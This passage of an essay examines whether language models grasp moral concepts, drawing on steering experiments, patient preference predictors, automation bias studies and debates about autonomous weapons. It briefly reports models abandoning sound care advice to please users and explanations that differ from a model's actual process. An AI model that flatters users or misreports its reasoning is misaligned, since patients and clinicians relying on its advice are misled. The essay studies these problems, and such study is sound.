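4. They scale the result to length one. It is now a direction, which represents how the model's internal state differs, on average, when a text is about harm.

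Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) for texts about harm and (2, −2) for texts about broken conventions. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly a new text registers as being about harm, the researchers multiply each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A story about a man kicking a dog, with activation (4, 3), scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. A story about a man who wears pyjamas to the office, with activation (2, 1), scores 2.

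To check whether the directions worked beyond their own scenarios, Yu and colleagues tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled with the moral concerns they expressed. All five directions separated the relevant posts from the comparison posts in all seven base models. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal even in the best case, and these figures come from whichever layer gave the clearest result. Base models have not yet been trained on feedback, so the finding supports the view that a system can learn some of the structure of moral thought from text alone. Further training had mixed effects. For example, the care direction separated posts more clearly in one Llama model, while all five directions did so less clearly in one of the Qwen models.

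### Steering a model with a concept

So far this shows only a correlation. The direction might track harm without affecting what the model writes. To test whether it has an effect, Yu and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activation while it generates an answer. In the example above, adding five times (0.6, 0.8) to the pyjama story's (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which raises its harm score from 2 to 7. If later parts of the network use this direction, the model should respond as if harm mattered more.

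Yu and colleagues had the steered models answer a standard questionnaire about moral opinions. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, and shifted the other way when the researchers subtracted the direction. Moderate steering did not damage the models' general abilities, so the shifts were not just a result of such damage. This is the study's best evidence because it shows that the models use these directions to produce moral opinions.

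However, giving a moral opinion on a questionnaire is very different from advising Ruth, and even more different from making a decision about a patient. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests on language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat the results as patterns in a model's responses, not as evidence of an underlying psychological state. They also note that it is unsettled whether a term such as "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. Steering the models' moral concerns also shifted their answers about politics, in line with the known link between conservatism and an emphasis on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has captured how moral and political ideas are related. Another possibility is that a direction partly represents the kind of person who writes in a certain way.

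Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain why experiments like these cannot easily settle such questions. They distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here a direction inside the model, from its content, which is what it represents. Researchers can find the vehicle without knowing its content. The harm direction might represent harm, or it might represent the words people use to describe harm, since the two usually appear together in texts. Researchers could test this with a text that describes cruelty in innocent words, like the story of the dinner table just out of reach. If the direction responded to that story, but not to one in which a physiotherapist moved the table by agreement, it would more plausibly represent harm.

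### Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers

Even if a direction does represent harm, that leaves open how much the model understands about harm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as a grasp of how things are connected and distinguishes three tiers of it.

The first is conceptual understanding, in which a model represents many different appearances of one thing with a single internal feature. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers found it in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and nothing else activated it as strongly. When the researchers set the feature to ten times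 its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

At the second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects such features into facts and keeps track of them as they change. To advise Ruth, it would have to represent that her colleague signed the record without making the checks. If she added that he had since confessed to the manager, it would also have to update its picture of what she still had to decide. The third tier is principled understanding, which replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that explains them. Beckmann and Queloz point to a phenomenon called grokking, in which a model apparently only memorises its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. The model usually becomes simpler inside at about the same time, as if a general rule had replaced the memorised examples.

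The evidence about moral concepts mostly belongs to the first tier. Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, and found that in one Llama model the broad concern with harm divided into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Someone would need that kind of distinction to recognise cruelty that causes no physical injury. But it doesn't show that the model keeps track of who wronged whom, or that anything like a principle underlies its judgements about wrongs. The experiments also didn't test for mercy or forgiveness, which depend on a history between people and may be harder to capture in a single direction than harm is.

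Beckmann and Queloz add that a model's higher mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones, such as memorised phrases and shallow associations, and that the model may use different mechanisms for different tasks. This helps explain why, in behavioural tests, the same model can list nearly everything a philosopher would say about Ruth's dilemma and then change its verdict because of a label. It would be too simple to say that such a model either understands or doesn't. Good and bad mechanisms can produce equally fluent text, which makes them hard to tell apart for anyone who has to rely on the model.

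### Emotion concepts and care

Claude 3 Sonnet had features for emotional expressions as well as for bridges, and the Llama model had a distress feature, which belonged to the set that Yu and colleagues tested by steering. In most cases, steering with features from this set shifted the models' opinions at least as much as steering with the broader directions. So something in these models responds to descriptions of distress and influences their moral opinions, which might seem to be evidence that the models care.

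But representing someone's distress is not the same as feeling distress or caring about that person. The carer who puts the old woman's dinner out of reach must represent her distress very accurately, since he enjoys it. He differs from the young nurse who reports him in what that distress leads each of them to do. An internal study of care would therefore have to show that a model's representation of someone's suffering reliably leads it to try to relieve that suffering, even when it could gain higher ratings or finish a task faster by ignoring it. Showing that the representation shifts the model's answers to a questionnaire is only a small step in that direction.

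Behavioural tests are not much better at detecting care. Most tests of moral judgement barely distinguish psychopaths from other people, so a good score cannot show that a model cares. The problem is worse with models because developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that sound caring. We should expect a kind reply to Ruth both from a model that cares about her and from one that has only learned what people like to read.

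Behaviour is still some evidence of whether a model cares. A model would seem less likely to care about Ruth's patient if its concern disappeared whenever somebody reworded the question, and more likely to care if it protected patients over months of work when it could have done otherwise and had no reason to think anyone was checking. How much this would prove depends on what care is. On a view like Harry Frankfurt's, caring about something consists mainly of having stable motives, so enough behaviour of the right kind would nearly settle the question. But if caring requires feeling something, the behaviour would leave open whether the model feels anything.

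Acquaintance is even harder to test. A model learned to describe grief and guilt from people who had felt them, so its descriptions would be good whether or not it had felt either. When a widow describes her loneliness, we believe her partly because she has the same kind of brain as we do and a life that gave her something to be lonely about. A model lacks that background, so its descriptions are much weaker evidence of experience. Examining its internals doesn't yet help either, because nobody knows which internal features, if any, would show that a system has experiences.

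| Kind of grasp | Evidence for | Evidence against | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal command | Raters prefer GPT-4's explanations to students' (Aharoni and colleagues); experts find its advice about as useful as Appiah's (Meincke and colleagues) | Style accounts for some of the preference | Strong, and mostly in favour |
| Application | Models' rubrics cover over 80% of philosophers' considerations (Zhu and Lazar); internal directions for moral concerns affect models' opinions (Yu and colleagues) | Labels, wording and irrelevant emotional details change verdicts; ordinary answers meet only about 70% of the criteria | Moderate and mixed: better for noticing considerations than for weighing them |
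| Care | Features for suffering and distress influence moral opinions | Verdicts that change with the wording suggest no settled concern | Weak in both directions |
| Acquaintance | Convincing descriptions of feelings, which models could have learned from people | None from these tests; the case against rests on what models lack, such as a body and a human life | Almost none in either direction |

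## Whether good decisions require understanding, tested on medical choices

Language models can list most of what matters in a moral dilemma, but changing a label or adding an irrelevant detail sometimes reverses their verdicts. Many people who accept the delegation premise would cite this kind of unreliability as their reason. They expect a decision-maker that doesn't grasp the concepts at stake to do well on cases like those it learned from but to fail, perhaps badly, on different ones.

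In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs on the records of pneumonia patients to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for them and sent them straight to intensive care, where most recovered. If a hospital had followed the program and sent these patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk, and some would probably have died. Anyone who understood why the asthmatic patients had survived would have foreseen this. The researchers caught the mistake because they could read the program's rules. Their neural network made more accurate predictions, but it might have learned the same rule in a form they couldn't read, so they decided not to use it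 on patients.

This reliability defence makes the delegation premise depend on evidence, since the defence would fail if a system without moral understanding handled unfamiliar cases as well as people do. Some who accept the premise would not let it depend on such evidence. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that a computer without consciousness or pain cannot know the full weight of moral reasons, and adds that the problem is not that its decisions would be morally worse. A record of good decisions could therefore answer the reliability defence but not this objection.

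### Judging a computer by its record

The philosopher James Moor replied to Weizenbaum's book three years later in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He thought that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question that nobody can settle by reflecting on what computers are. Weizenbaum had compared the computer to an outsider in a foreign culture. Moor answered that outsiders often lack information, but an informed outsider can be perfectly competent. Similarly, a computer may be very good at choosing drugs for an infection even though it never catches one.

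For Moor, the right evidence of competence depends on the kind of decision. When the standards are clear, results can be enough. A woman who regularly picks winning horses is good at it, even if she can't explain her choices. The standards for grading essays are fuzzy, and nobody can simply count the correct grades, so a professor's justifications matter more. Moor's best example of a computer that could justify its decisions was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics. If a doctor asked how it had reached a conclusion, it would show the rules it had used. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

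These tests are sensible, but the reliability defence concerns the cases that a record leaves out. Moor recognised part of this problem when he asked for records from a variety of situations. Justifications can also help, as the readable rule about asthma did. But a language model's justification is weaker evidence than MYCIN's, because a model's explanation can differ from the process that produced its verdict.

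Moor considered several general limits on what computers may decide and rejected most of them. He denied, for example, that people must always be able to override a computer. He argued that if computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it might be better to prevent people from doing so. The one limit he kept was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in a reply that shares Moor's title, objects that this is impossible because values are intertwined with the decisions themselves. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study, gives her some support. It found that medical language models differ in their starting values and in how far they respond to patients' stated wishes. If a model tends to recommend surgery over comfort care, its recommendations already reflect a judgment about how much suffering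 an extra month of life is worth, although nobody asked it to choose any values.

Daniel Dennett went further than Moor, arguing in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) that competence without comprehension is the normal condition of living things. Termites build tall, ventilated mounds, though no termite has a plan or any idea what ventilation is for. Dennett thought that human comprehension is built from such competences and comes in degrees. On his view, a thinker that could do everything a comprehending person can do would lack nothing needed for comprehension.

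Dennett also used the story of a digger wasp, which illustrates the danger. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, and then pulls it in. She is competent as long as nobody moves the cricket. If an experimenter moves it a few centimetres during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she may do this dozens of times. Some wasps do break out of the routine, so the story somewhat overstates how rigid they are.

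If Dennett is right, a system that could handle every sort of unfamiliar case would already understand, and the reliability defence would amount to little more than the claim that unreliable deciders are unreliable. The defence still has some force in practice, because nobody can test a system on every sort of case. A hospital that knows a doctor understands why asthma matters has grounds to trust her with a patient unlike any she has treated before. But a long record of handling surprising cases well might provide the same assurance. Someone who accepts the delegation premise only because of reliability should therefore be willing to give it up if such a record ever exists.

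### How well relatives choose

Medical decisions for patients who cannot speak for themselves are a good test because researchers have measured how well people make them. Walter, a hypothetical 74-year-old, has had a severe stroke and is on a ventilator. His doctors think he might get home after months of treatment but would probably never talk again. He left no instructions, so they ask his daughter Nora what he would want.

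Such cases are common. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70 per cent of deaths in American intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and only about 5 per cent of patients can make that decision themselves. If a patient left instructions, doctors should follow them. Otherwise, a surrogate such as Nora should decide as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgment. A surrogate who knows too little about the patient's wishes to do that should choose what is best for the patient.

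In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes. The studies used hypothetical scenarios because, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, nobody can ask an unconscious patient what he wants. In one scenario, the patient is in a coma after a stroke and can't breathe without a machine. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want and separately asked each surrogate to predict the patient's answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs.

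*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices 68 per cent of the time. They did better when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79 per cent) than when it involved dementia (58 per cent). On a question with two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. Relatives presumably understand love, dignity and fear of dependence as well as anyone, but this did not help them much with dementia. They were also much worse at predicting choices about an unfamiliar condition, which is the same weakness that the reliability defence attributes to machines.

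Part of the explanation may be that people consult their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions and to predict their partners' decisions. Participants predicted that their partners would choose much as they had themselves. *I Wish I Knew* reports that talking beforehand may not make surrogates significantly more accurate, though it does make them less likely to say that they don't know.

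None of this shows that Nora would choose badly. The patients in these studies answered questions about situations they had never been in, and some would have changed their minds. But the human standard a machine has to meet is lower than most people probably think.

### Predicting a patient's wishes

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid, the patient preference predictor, based on the finding that people's wishes about treatment correlate with characteristics such as age, education and religion. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare an unconscious patient with the people in the survey. It might estimate that 72 per cent of people like Walter would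 refuse months of treatment if they were unlikely to speak again (the number is invented). The predictor would do this without any concept of dignity or of a life worth living.

Many critics disliked basing a decision about one patient on what other people want. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, questionnaires and medical records. Anyone could then ask the model what the patient would have chosen, and it could give reasons. A later defence, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a model that cites an old email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't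 communicate. A surrogate could then find the email and judge how much it should count.

The best test so far is of a method that falls between the two proposals. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used information hospitals are likely to have, and the third added information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their partners did, and average accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. Two of the developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor, which makes the result a little more persuasive.

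This is good evidence that a system with no grasp of what is at stake can match relatives on one common question. It is much weaker evidence about Walter, whose case involves months of treatment and life without speech. Accuracy near 70 per cent can also be easy to achieve. If seven in ten people want resuscitation, always predicting yes gives 70 per cent accuracy. The models still beat the partners, but that may be as much because the partners predicted poorly as because the models predicted well.

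Nobody had yet tested the full personalised predictor when Earp and colleagues published their defence in April 2026, though they were working on a prototype. They cite a study in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted a wide range of people's attitudes and preferences with a reported accuracy of about 85 per cent, but these were not decisions about medical treatment. A language model might also change its answer to please the user. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), models advised people on the care of elderly patients. By the fifth turn of the conversation, they had switched their advice in about 15 per cent of cases when the user was neutral, and in about 45 per cent when the user favoured a worse option. If a predictor did the same and Nora hinted at what she hoped to hear, it might present her wishes as her father's.

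Testing a predictor on real patients is harder than testing it on a survey. A project using patient data from Harborview, an American hospital, aims to predict patients' wishes correctly about two-thirds of the time. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, its developer can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say what they would have wanted. Patients who die may have had different wishes from those who recover, and even the survivors may have changed their minds because of what happened to them.

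### Two deciders with similar averages

Suppose Walter would want the treatment, although most men like him would refuse it. He spent eleven years looking after his wife, who could not speak after an illness, and he once told an old workmate that those had been good years and that he would accept the same kind of life himself. A survey with no questions about such experiences would not reveal this. Nora might miss it too, if she remembers those years mainly as a burden on her father.

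Patients with unusual wishes matter when a hospital compares deciders. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 900 have wishes typical of people like them and 100 have unusual ones. Decider A makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, while Decider B does better than A with the typical patients but is nearly always wrong about the others.

| | 900 typical patients | 100 unusual patients | All 1,000 |
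|---|---|---|---|
| Decider A | 630 right (70%) | 70 right (70%) | 700 right (70%) |
| Decider B | 702 right (78%) | 8 right (8%) | 710 right (71%) |

A hospital that looked only at the last column would choose B. Compared with A, B makes the right choice for 72 more typical patients and 62 fewer unusual ones. It seems unfair to make unusual patients bear almost all the risk for ten more correct decisions overall. They could also object that B hardly responds to their wishes, since it treats nearly all of them as though they wanted what other people want.

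B's average would also be a poor guide to its accuracy at another hospital. If 300 of that hospital's 1,000 patients had unusual wishes, B would be right about 546 typical patients and 24 unusual ones, or 57 per cent of the total, while A would still be right about 70 per cent. This illustrates the reliability defence, because B's slight lead over A depends on few patients having unusual wishes.

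However, the hospital may be able to predict B's errors. If it could identify the unusual patients in advance, it could use B for the typical ones and A for the rest, and get 772 decisions right. But finding out that Walter is unusual takes most of the work of finding out what he wants. Somebody has to ask about his marriage and listen to the answer, or a system has to find his message to the workmate and see why it matters.

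Either the human or the machine could be B. A relative who assumes that the patient shares her own wishes will go wrong mainly with patients who differ from their families, so her errors are concentrated too. Starke and Jox worried that a personalised language model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data, which would make it resemble B. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on how strongly developers train it on the patient's own material, and that only experiments can show how well the model would work. That seems right, but the experiments will need to report results for unusual patients separately.

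Even equal accuracy for every group might not be enough. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain less about what marginalised patients want, and that an order not to resuscitate can reflect a patient's trust in doctors as well as his wishes. An accuracy percentage also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. If the doctors wrongly withdraw treatment from Walter, he dies. If they wrongly continue, he may suffer months of treatment he didn't want, but they can still stop when they learn more.

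### Whether a correct guess respects the patient

Even if the predictor is right about Walter, some critics would say that it has not respected him. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* helps to show why by separating two parts of substituted judgment, the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that people ought to decide the same way. A predictor addresses only what the patient would have decided. Similarly, a pollster who knows how you would have voted and fills in your ballot that way has not let you vote.

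*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that some critics object that a population-based predictor relies on facts such as a patient's race or age, when his own values ought to guide the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* argues more generally that a surrogate decision's legitimacy does not depend mainly on how accurately somebody predicted the patient's preferences. Starke and Jox thought that respecting a patient requires understanding his personal reasons, which people come to know through their relationship with him.

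Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what someone wanted is often enough. If a grandfather would refuse treatment were he in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, his family can respect that without knowing why. Earp and colleagues also doubt that most surrogates understand patients' reasons as well as critics suppose, because surrogates often predict the wrong choice.

This reply is convincing where the patient's wish clearly covers the situation, but less so where somebody has to interpret the wish. Walter might once have said he never wanted to be "a vegetable". To know whether that covers a life at home without speech, Nora would need some idea of what he feared. Understanding is useful here because it helps her apply his words to a situation he hadn't imagined, so this part of the objection is again about reliability.

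The comparison with voting is also a weaker objection than it looks. Unlike a voter who is awake, Walter cannot make his own choice, so somebody will decide for him whether or not they consult a predictor. Refusing to use good evidence about his wishes would be a poor way to respect him. He could also have authorised the predictor while he was well. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that a model could draft a person's instructions in advance for that person to correct and approve. The decision would then be the person's own, which would largely remove the objection.

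People may also care who decides. Walter might have wanted Nora to choose even if she was more likely to get it wrong, because he trusted her or thought it was a family matter. A hospital that followed a more accurate prediction instead would override one of his wishes to satisfy another.

### When a doctor follows the advice

Earp and colleagues want surrogates and doctors to use the predictor as one source of information among others, so a person would still make the decision. But suppose the hospital's system simply recommends withdrawing treatment. Walter's doctor is busy and has found the system reliable before, so she adopts the recommendation without asking for its reasons. Nora agrees because the doctor sounds sure. The doctor understands that the system is usually right, and Nora understands that her father will die. Neither understands why this is the right choice for him, and if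 the system doesn't either, then the decision has been made without anyone or anything understanding why it is right.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically, suggest that doctors often fail to notice when a recommendation is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real product with so many errors might lose its users' trust, so the size of the effect in hospitals is uncertain.

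Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. Doctors whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version was error-free. Having AI explain its recommendations doesn't consistently reduce automation bias either, and can even increase people's trust in wrong ones, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

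Warnings about AI advice can help doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in half of the cases. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But three other language models had supplied the ratings, so these doctors may have done better partly by relying on more machines, which would not mean that they understood the cases better.

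There is some evidence on the other side. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help were indistinguishable from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers conclude that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring, although the notes would also have been similar if the doctors would have reached the same assessments without the chatbot.

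Doctors can also trust good advice too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed invented cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If similar results hold for real patients, requiring doctors always to decide from their own understanding would make some diagnoses worse. This counts against the delegation premise for anyone who accepts it only because of reliability.

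A diagnosis, however, is a matter of fact. Doctors rely on blood tests without checking the chemistry, and nobody minds. Philosophers worry more about moral deference, which means accepting a moral verdict on someone else's word. In Alison Hills's example, Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong because her friend tells her so. David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014. He argued that if you know an adviser makes better moral judgements than you do, following your own judgement exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged, and your wish to work things out for yourself doesn't justify this. His argument seems especially strong when the person at risk is unconscious and cannot object.

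But it requires knowing that the adviser is more reliable. Sarah McGrath has pointed out that we can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but can check a moral adviser only by relying on our own moral judgements. This is Moor's problem of fuzzy standards again, and it is a reason for the doctor to treat the two parts of Walter's case differently. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how well a system predicts what he would have chosen, because that is a question of fact. But how sure people must be of the prediction before they let him die is a moral question, and no accuracy score shows that a system answers it well.

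If a system's only output is "withdraw treatment", that output combines a prediction with a moral judgement, and a doctor who follows it may not notice that she has accepted both. It would be better for the system to report that Walter would probably refuse treatment, state how uncertain this is, and show the evidence for and against it in what he wrote. The doctor and Nora would then have to decide whether the prediction is certain enough to act on. They could also check the evidence, for instance by ringing the old workmate to ask what Walter had meant.

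## Whether killing requires a decider who understands

People who accept the delegation premise only because machines make mistakes would have to give it up for a machine that made none. Several philosophers have defended the premise, or something close to it, on other grounds in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them.

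Anton, an imaginary twenty-year-old conscript, is driving a lorry full of ammunition. The laws of war allow the enemy to kill him. A gunner twenty kilometres away could bombard the road. A pilot could watch the lorry through a drone's camera and fire a missile. Or a commander could send out an autonomous drone to destroy military vehicles, and it could find the lorry an hour later, while the commander was asleep. If the drone never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, anyone who thinks it must not kill Anton has to give an objection to it that does not also apply to the gunner's shell.

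The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is very broad, which makes this question harder. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), it covers the guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, as well as missiles that home in on radar. Few people think these weapons cross a moral line, so an objection that condemned all of them would probably rule out too much.

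### Acting for the right reasons

In influential work published in 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser proposed two such objections. They wanted objections that no improvement in technology could answer and that would not also condemn driverless cars. The simpler one, as set out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could write it down as a complete list of principles, and nobody can. Purves and his colleagues cite John McDowell, who doubted that anyone could reduce virtue to rules. But as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, a machine can also infer a pattern from sample cases, without a programmer writing out any principles. Language models learn this way, so the objection has lost much of its force.

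Their other objection allows that a weapon might attack all the right targets. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides in war whether someone lives or dies must act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon decides whether people live or die.
3. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to take a fact as counting in favour of an act, and no such weapon has these.
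4. So an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons.
5. Therefore, there is a serious moral objection to deploying one, even if it kills only lawful targets.

They do not claim that the objection is absolute, so other considerations could outweigh it. The third premise is easy to defend for a drone that only recognises lorries, but harder to defend for a system built on a language model, since some philosophers think such models have beliefs and desires.

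The first premise comes from just war theory, the tradition about when and how people may fight. A state that goes to war with a just cause must also be fighting for that cause, not using it as a pretext. Purves and his colleagues extend this rule from states to individual soldiers. Dombrovszki (2021) notes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the extension isn't part of the traditional theory, although Augustine and Aquinas did care about a soldier's state of mind.

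Purves and his colleagues support the extension by imagining a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never regards somebody's suffering as a reason not to do something. He joins the army in a just war because he loves following orders, and he kills large numbers of enemy soldiers without breaking any rules. If we are uneasy about sending him to fight, they argue, we should be just as uneasy about sending an autonomous weapon.

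Part of this unease probably comes from the suspicion that a real man like this would sooner or later do something terrible. In the story he won't, but that is hard to keep in mind. Any remaining unease is about his not caring. The sociopath can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, as psychopaths can often tell cruelty from bad manners, but he doesn't care about the difference. So a weapon that passed every test of recognising moral considerations would still not satisfy Purves and his colleagues.

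A soldier who kills from hatred is a better test of the first premise, because he does act for a reason, though a bad one. Suppose he despises Anton's people and is delighted to have the lorry in his sights. Most of us would think worse of him than of a comrade who fired the same shot reluctantly to protect a town. If his sergeant knew how he felt, she should certainly keep him away from prisoners. But it would be strange to say that she had to let the shells through because the only man with a clear shot would enjoy taking it. His case seems to fit a more general view, defended by philosophers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, that an agent's intentions usually bear on what we should think of the agent, not on whether the act is permissible.

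Some people prefer human soldiers to autonomous weapons because humans can kill for the right reasons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that this objection "cuts both ways", since a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, concludes that such a weapon is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not, and that only ideal troops would be better. That conclusion seems hasty, since it might be worth accepting a few hateful soldiers to have many decent ones. But many soldiers fire because they are frightened, because their friends are in danger, or because someone told them to. If none of these counts as a right reason, then requiring right reasons would rule out most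 of the killing in most just wars.

Landmines raise a different problem. A mine kills whoever treads on it, for no reason at all, but people object to mines because they kill children and go on killing after the war, not because they kill without a reason. Purves and his colleagues can answer that a mine doesn't decide anything, so their requirement doesn't apply. But suppose an engineer adds a camera so that the mine explodes under soldiers but not under farmers or children. The mine now selects its victims, so on their view it has a moral defect that the old mine lacked. They accept this, and say that protecting civilians could outweigh the defect. This is sensible, but it is odd to count the change as a defect at all, since the new mine would treat Anton no worse than the old one would.

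The example does suggest a way to make the second premise more precise, which is to define deciding as settling a question that people left open. A camera that must tell a soldier from a shepherd with an old rifle settles such a question, whereas a mine set to go off under any weight above thirty kilograms explodes whoever is standing on it. The premise is therefore more plausible for weapons that must interpret what people are doing than for a missile that homes in on radar.

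### The reasons of the people who deploy the weapon

Perhaps the commander's reasons are the ones that count. She sent out the drone to stop Anton's shells from reaching guns that are firing on a town, which is as good a reason to kill as anyone has in war. Susanne Burri, quoted in Arandjelović (2023), thinks a conscientious commander's judgement about where to deploy such a weapon is enough. Michael Robillard goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* and thinks the weapon's supposed decision consists only of the earlier decisions of the people who designed, programmed and deployed it.

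If an officer's reasons for attacking a place justify using artillery, they should also justify using a drone that is at least as selective about whom it hits. Purves and his colleagues could object that the commander had a reason to attack vehicles on the road but no reason to kill Anton in particular, because she never considered him. But an officer who orders a bombardment of the road doesn't consider him either.

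A more serious problem is that commanders sometimes have terrible reasons. A general who wants to massacre a town needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and some may refuse because they understand what he is asking. With obedient machines, he would need hardly anyone. This is a strong reason to keep people involved in killing, but the danger comes from obedience. A machine that understood exactly what a massacre was and carried out the order anyway would be just as dangerous. And a machine with no understanding might block the order if somebody had built it to reject attacks on civilians and the general couldn't change the machine.

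It is also hard to exempt driverless cars from the argument. Dombrovszki points out that they too may have to make life-and-death decisions, as when a crash is unavoidable and the car can swerve towards one person or another. Purves and his colleagues could limit their requirement to deliberate killing, since nobody deploys driverless cars to kill people. That limit is reasonable, but it makes the argument less useful to defenders of the delegation premise, which covers every grave decision. Doctors who stop treating a dying patient, for example, do not usually intend his death, so the narrower requirement would not apply to them.

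### Being killed by something that does not know what a life is

Other critics focus on the person killed. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human being has considered the case and decided on it, so nobody may delegate the decision to a machine. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, told its Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. Both men think a person's dignity requires that they be killed, if at all, only by someone who can recognise what they are losing.

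Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, bases a similar argument on Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, and direct our hostility at whatever makes him a legitimate target. Sparrow infers that killing someone justly requires a kind of personal relationship with him. Skerker and colleagues report that he thinks nobody really chooses to kill that person when a robot chooses the target, and that this treats the enemy like vermin.

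George Orwell described having a clear shot at an enemy soldier during the Spanish Civil War. The man was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell didn't fire because the sight made him recognize the man as a fellow creature. The laws of war would have allowed the shot, and a drone that had learned only to identify enemy soldiers would have taken it.

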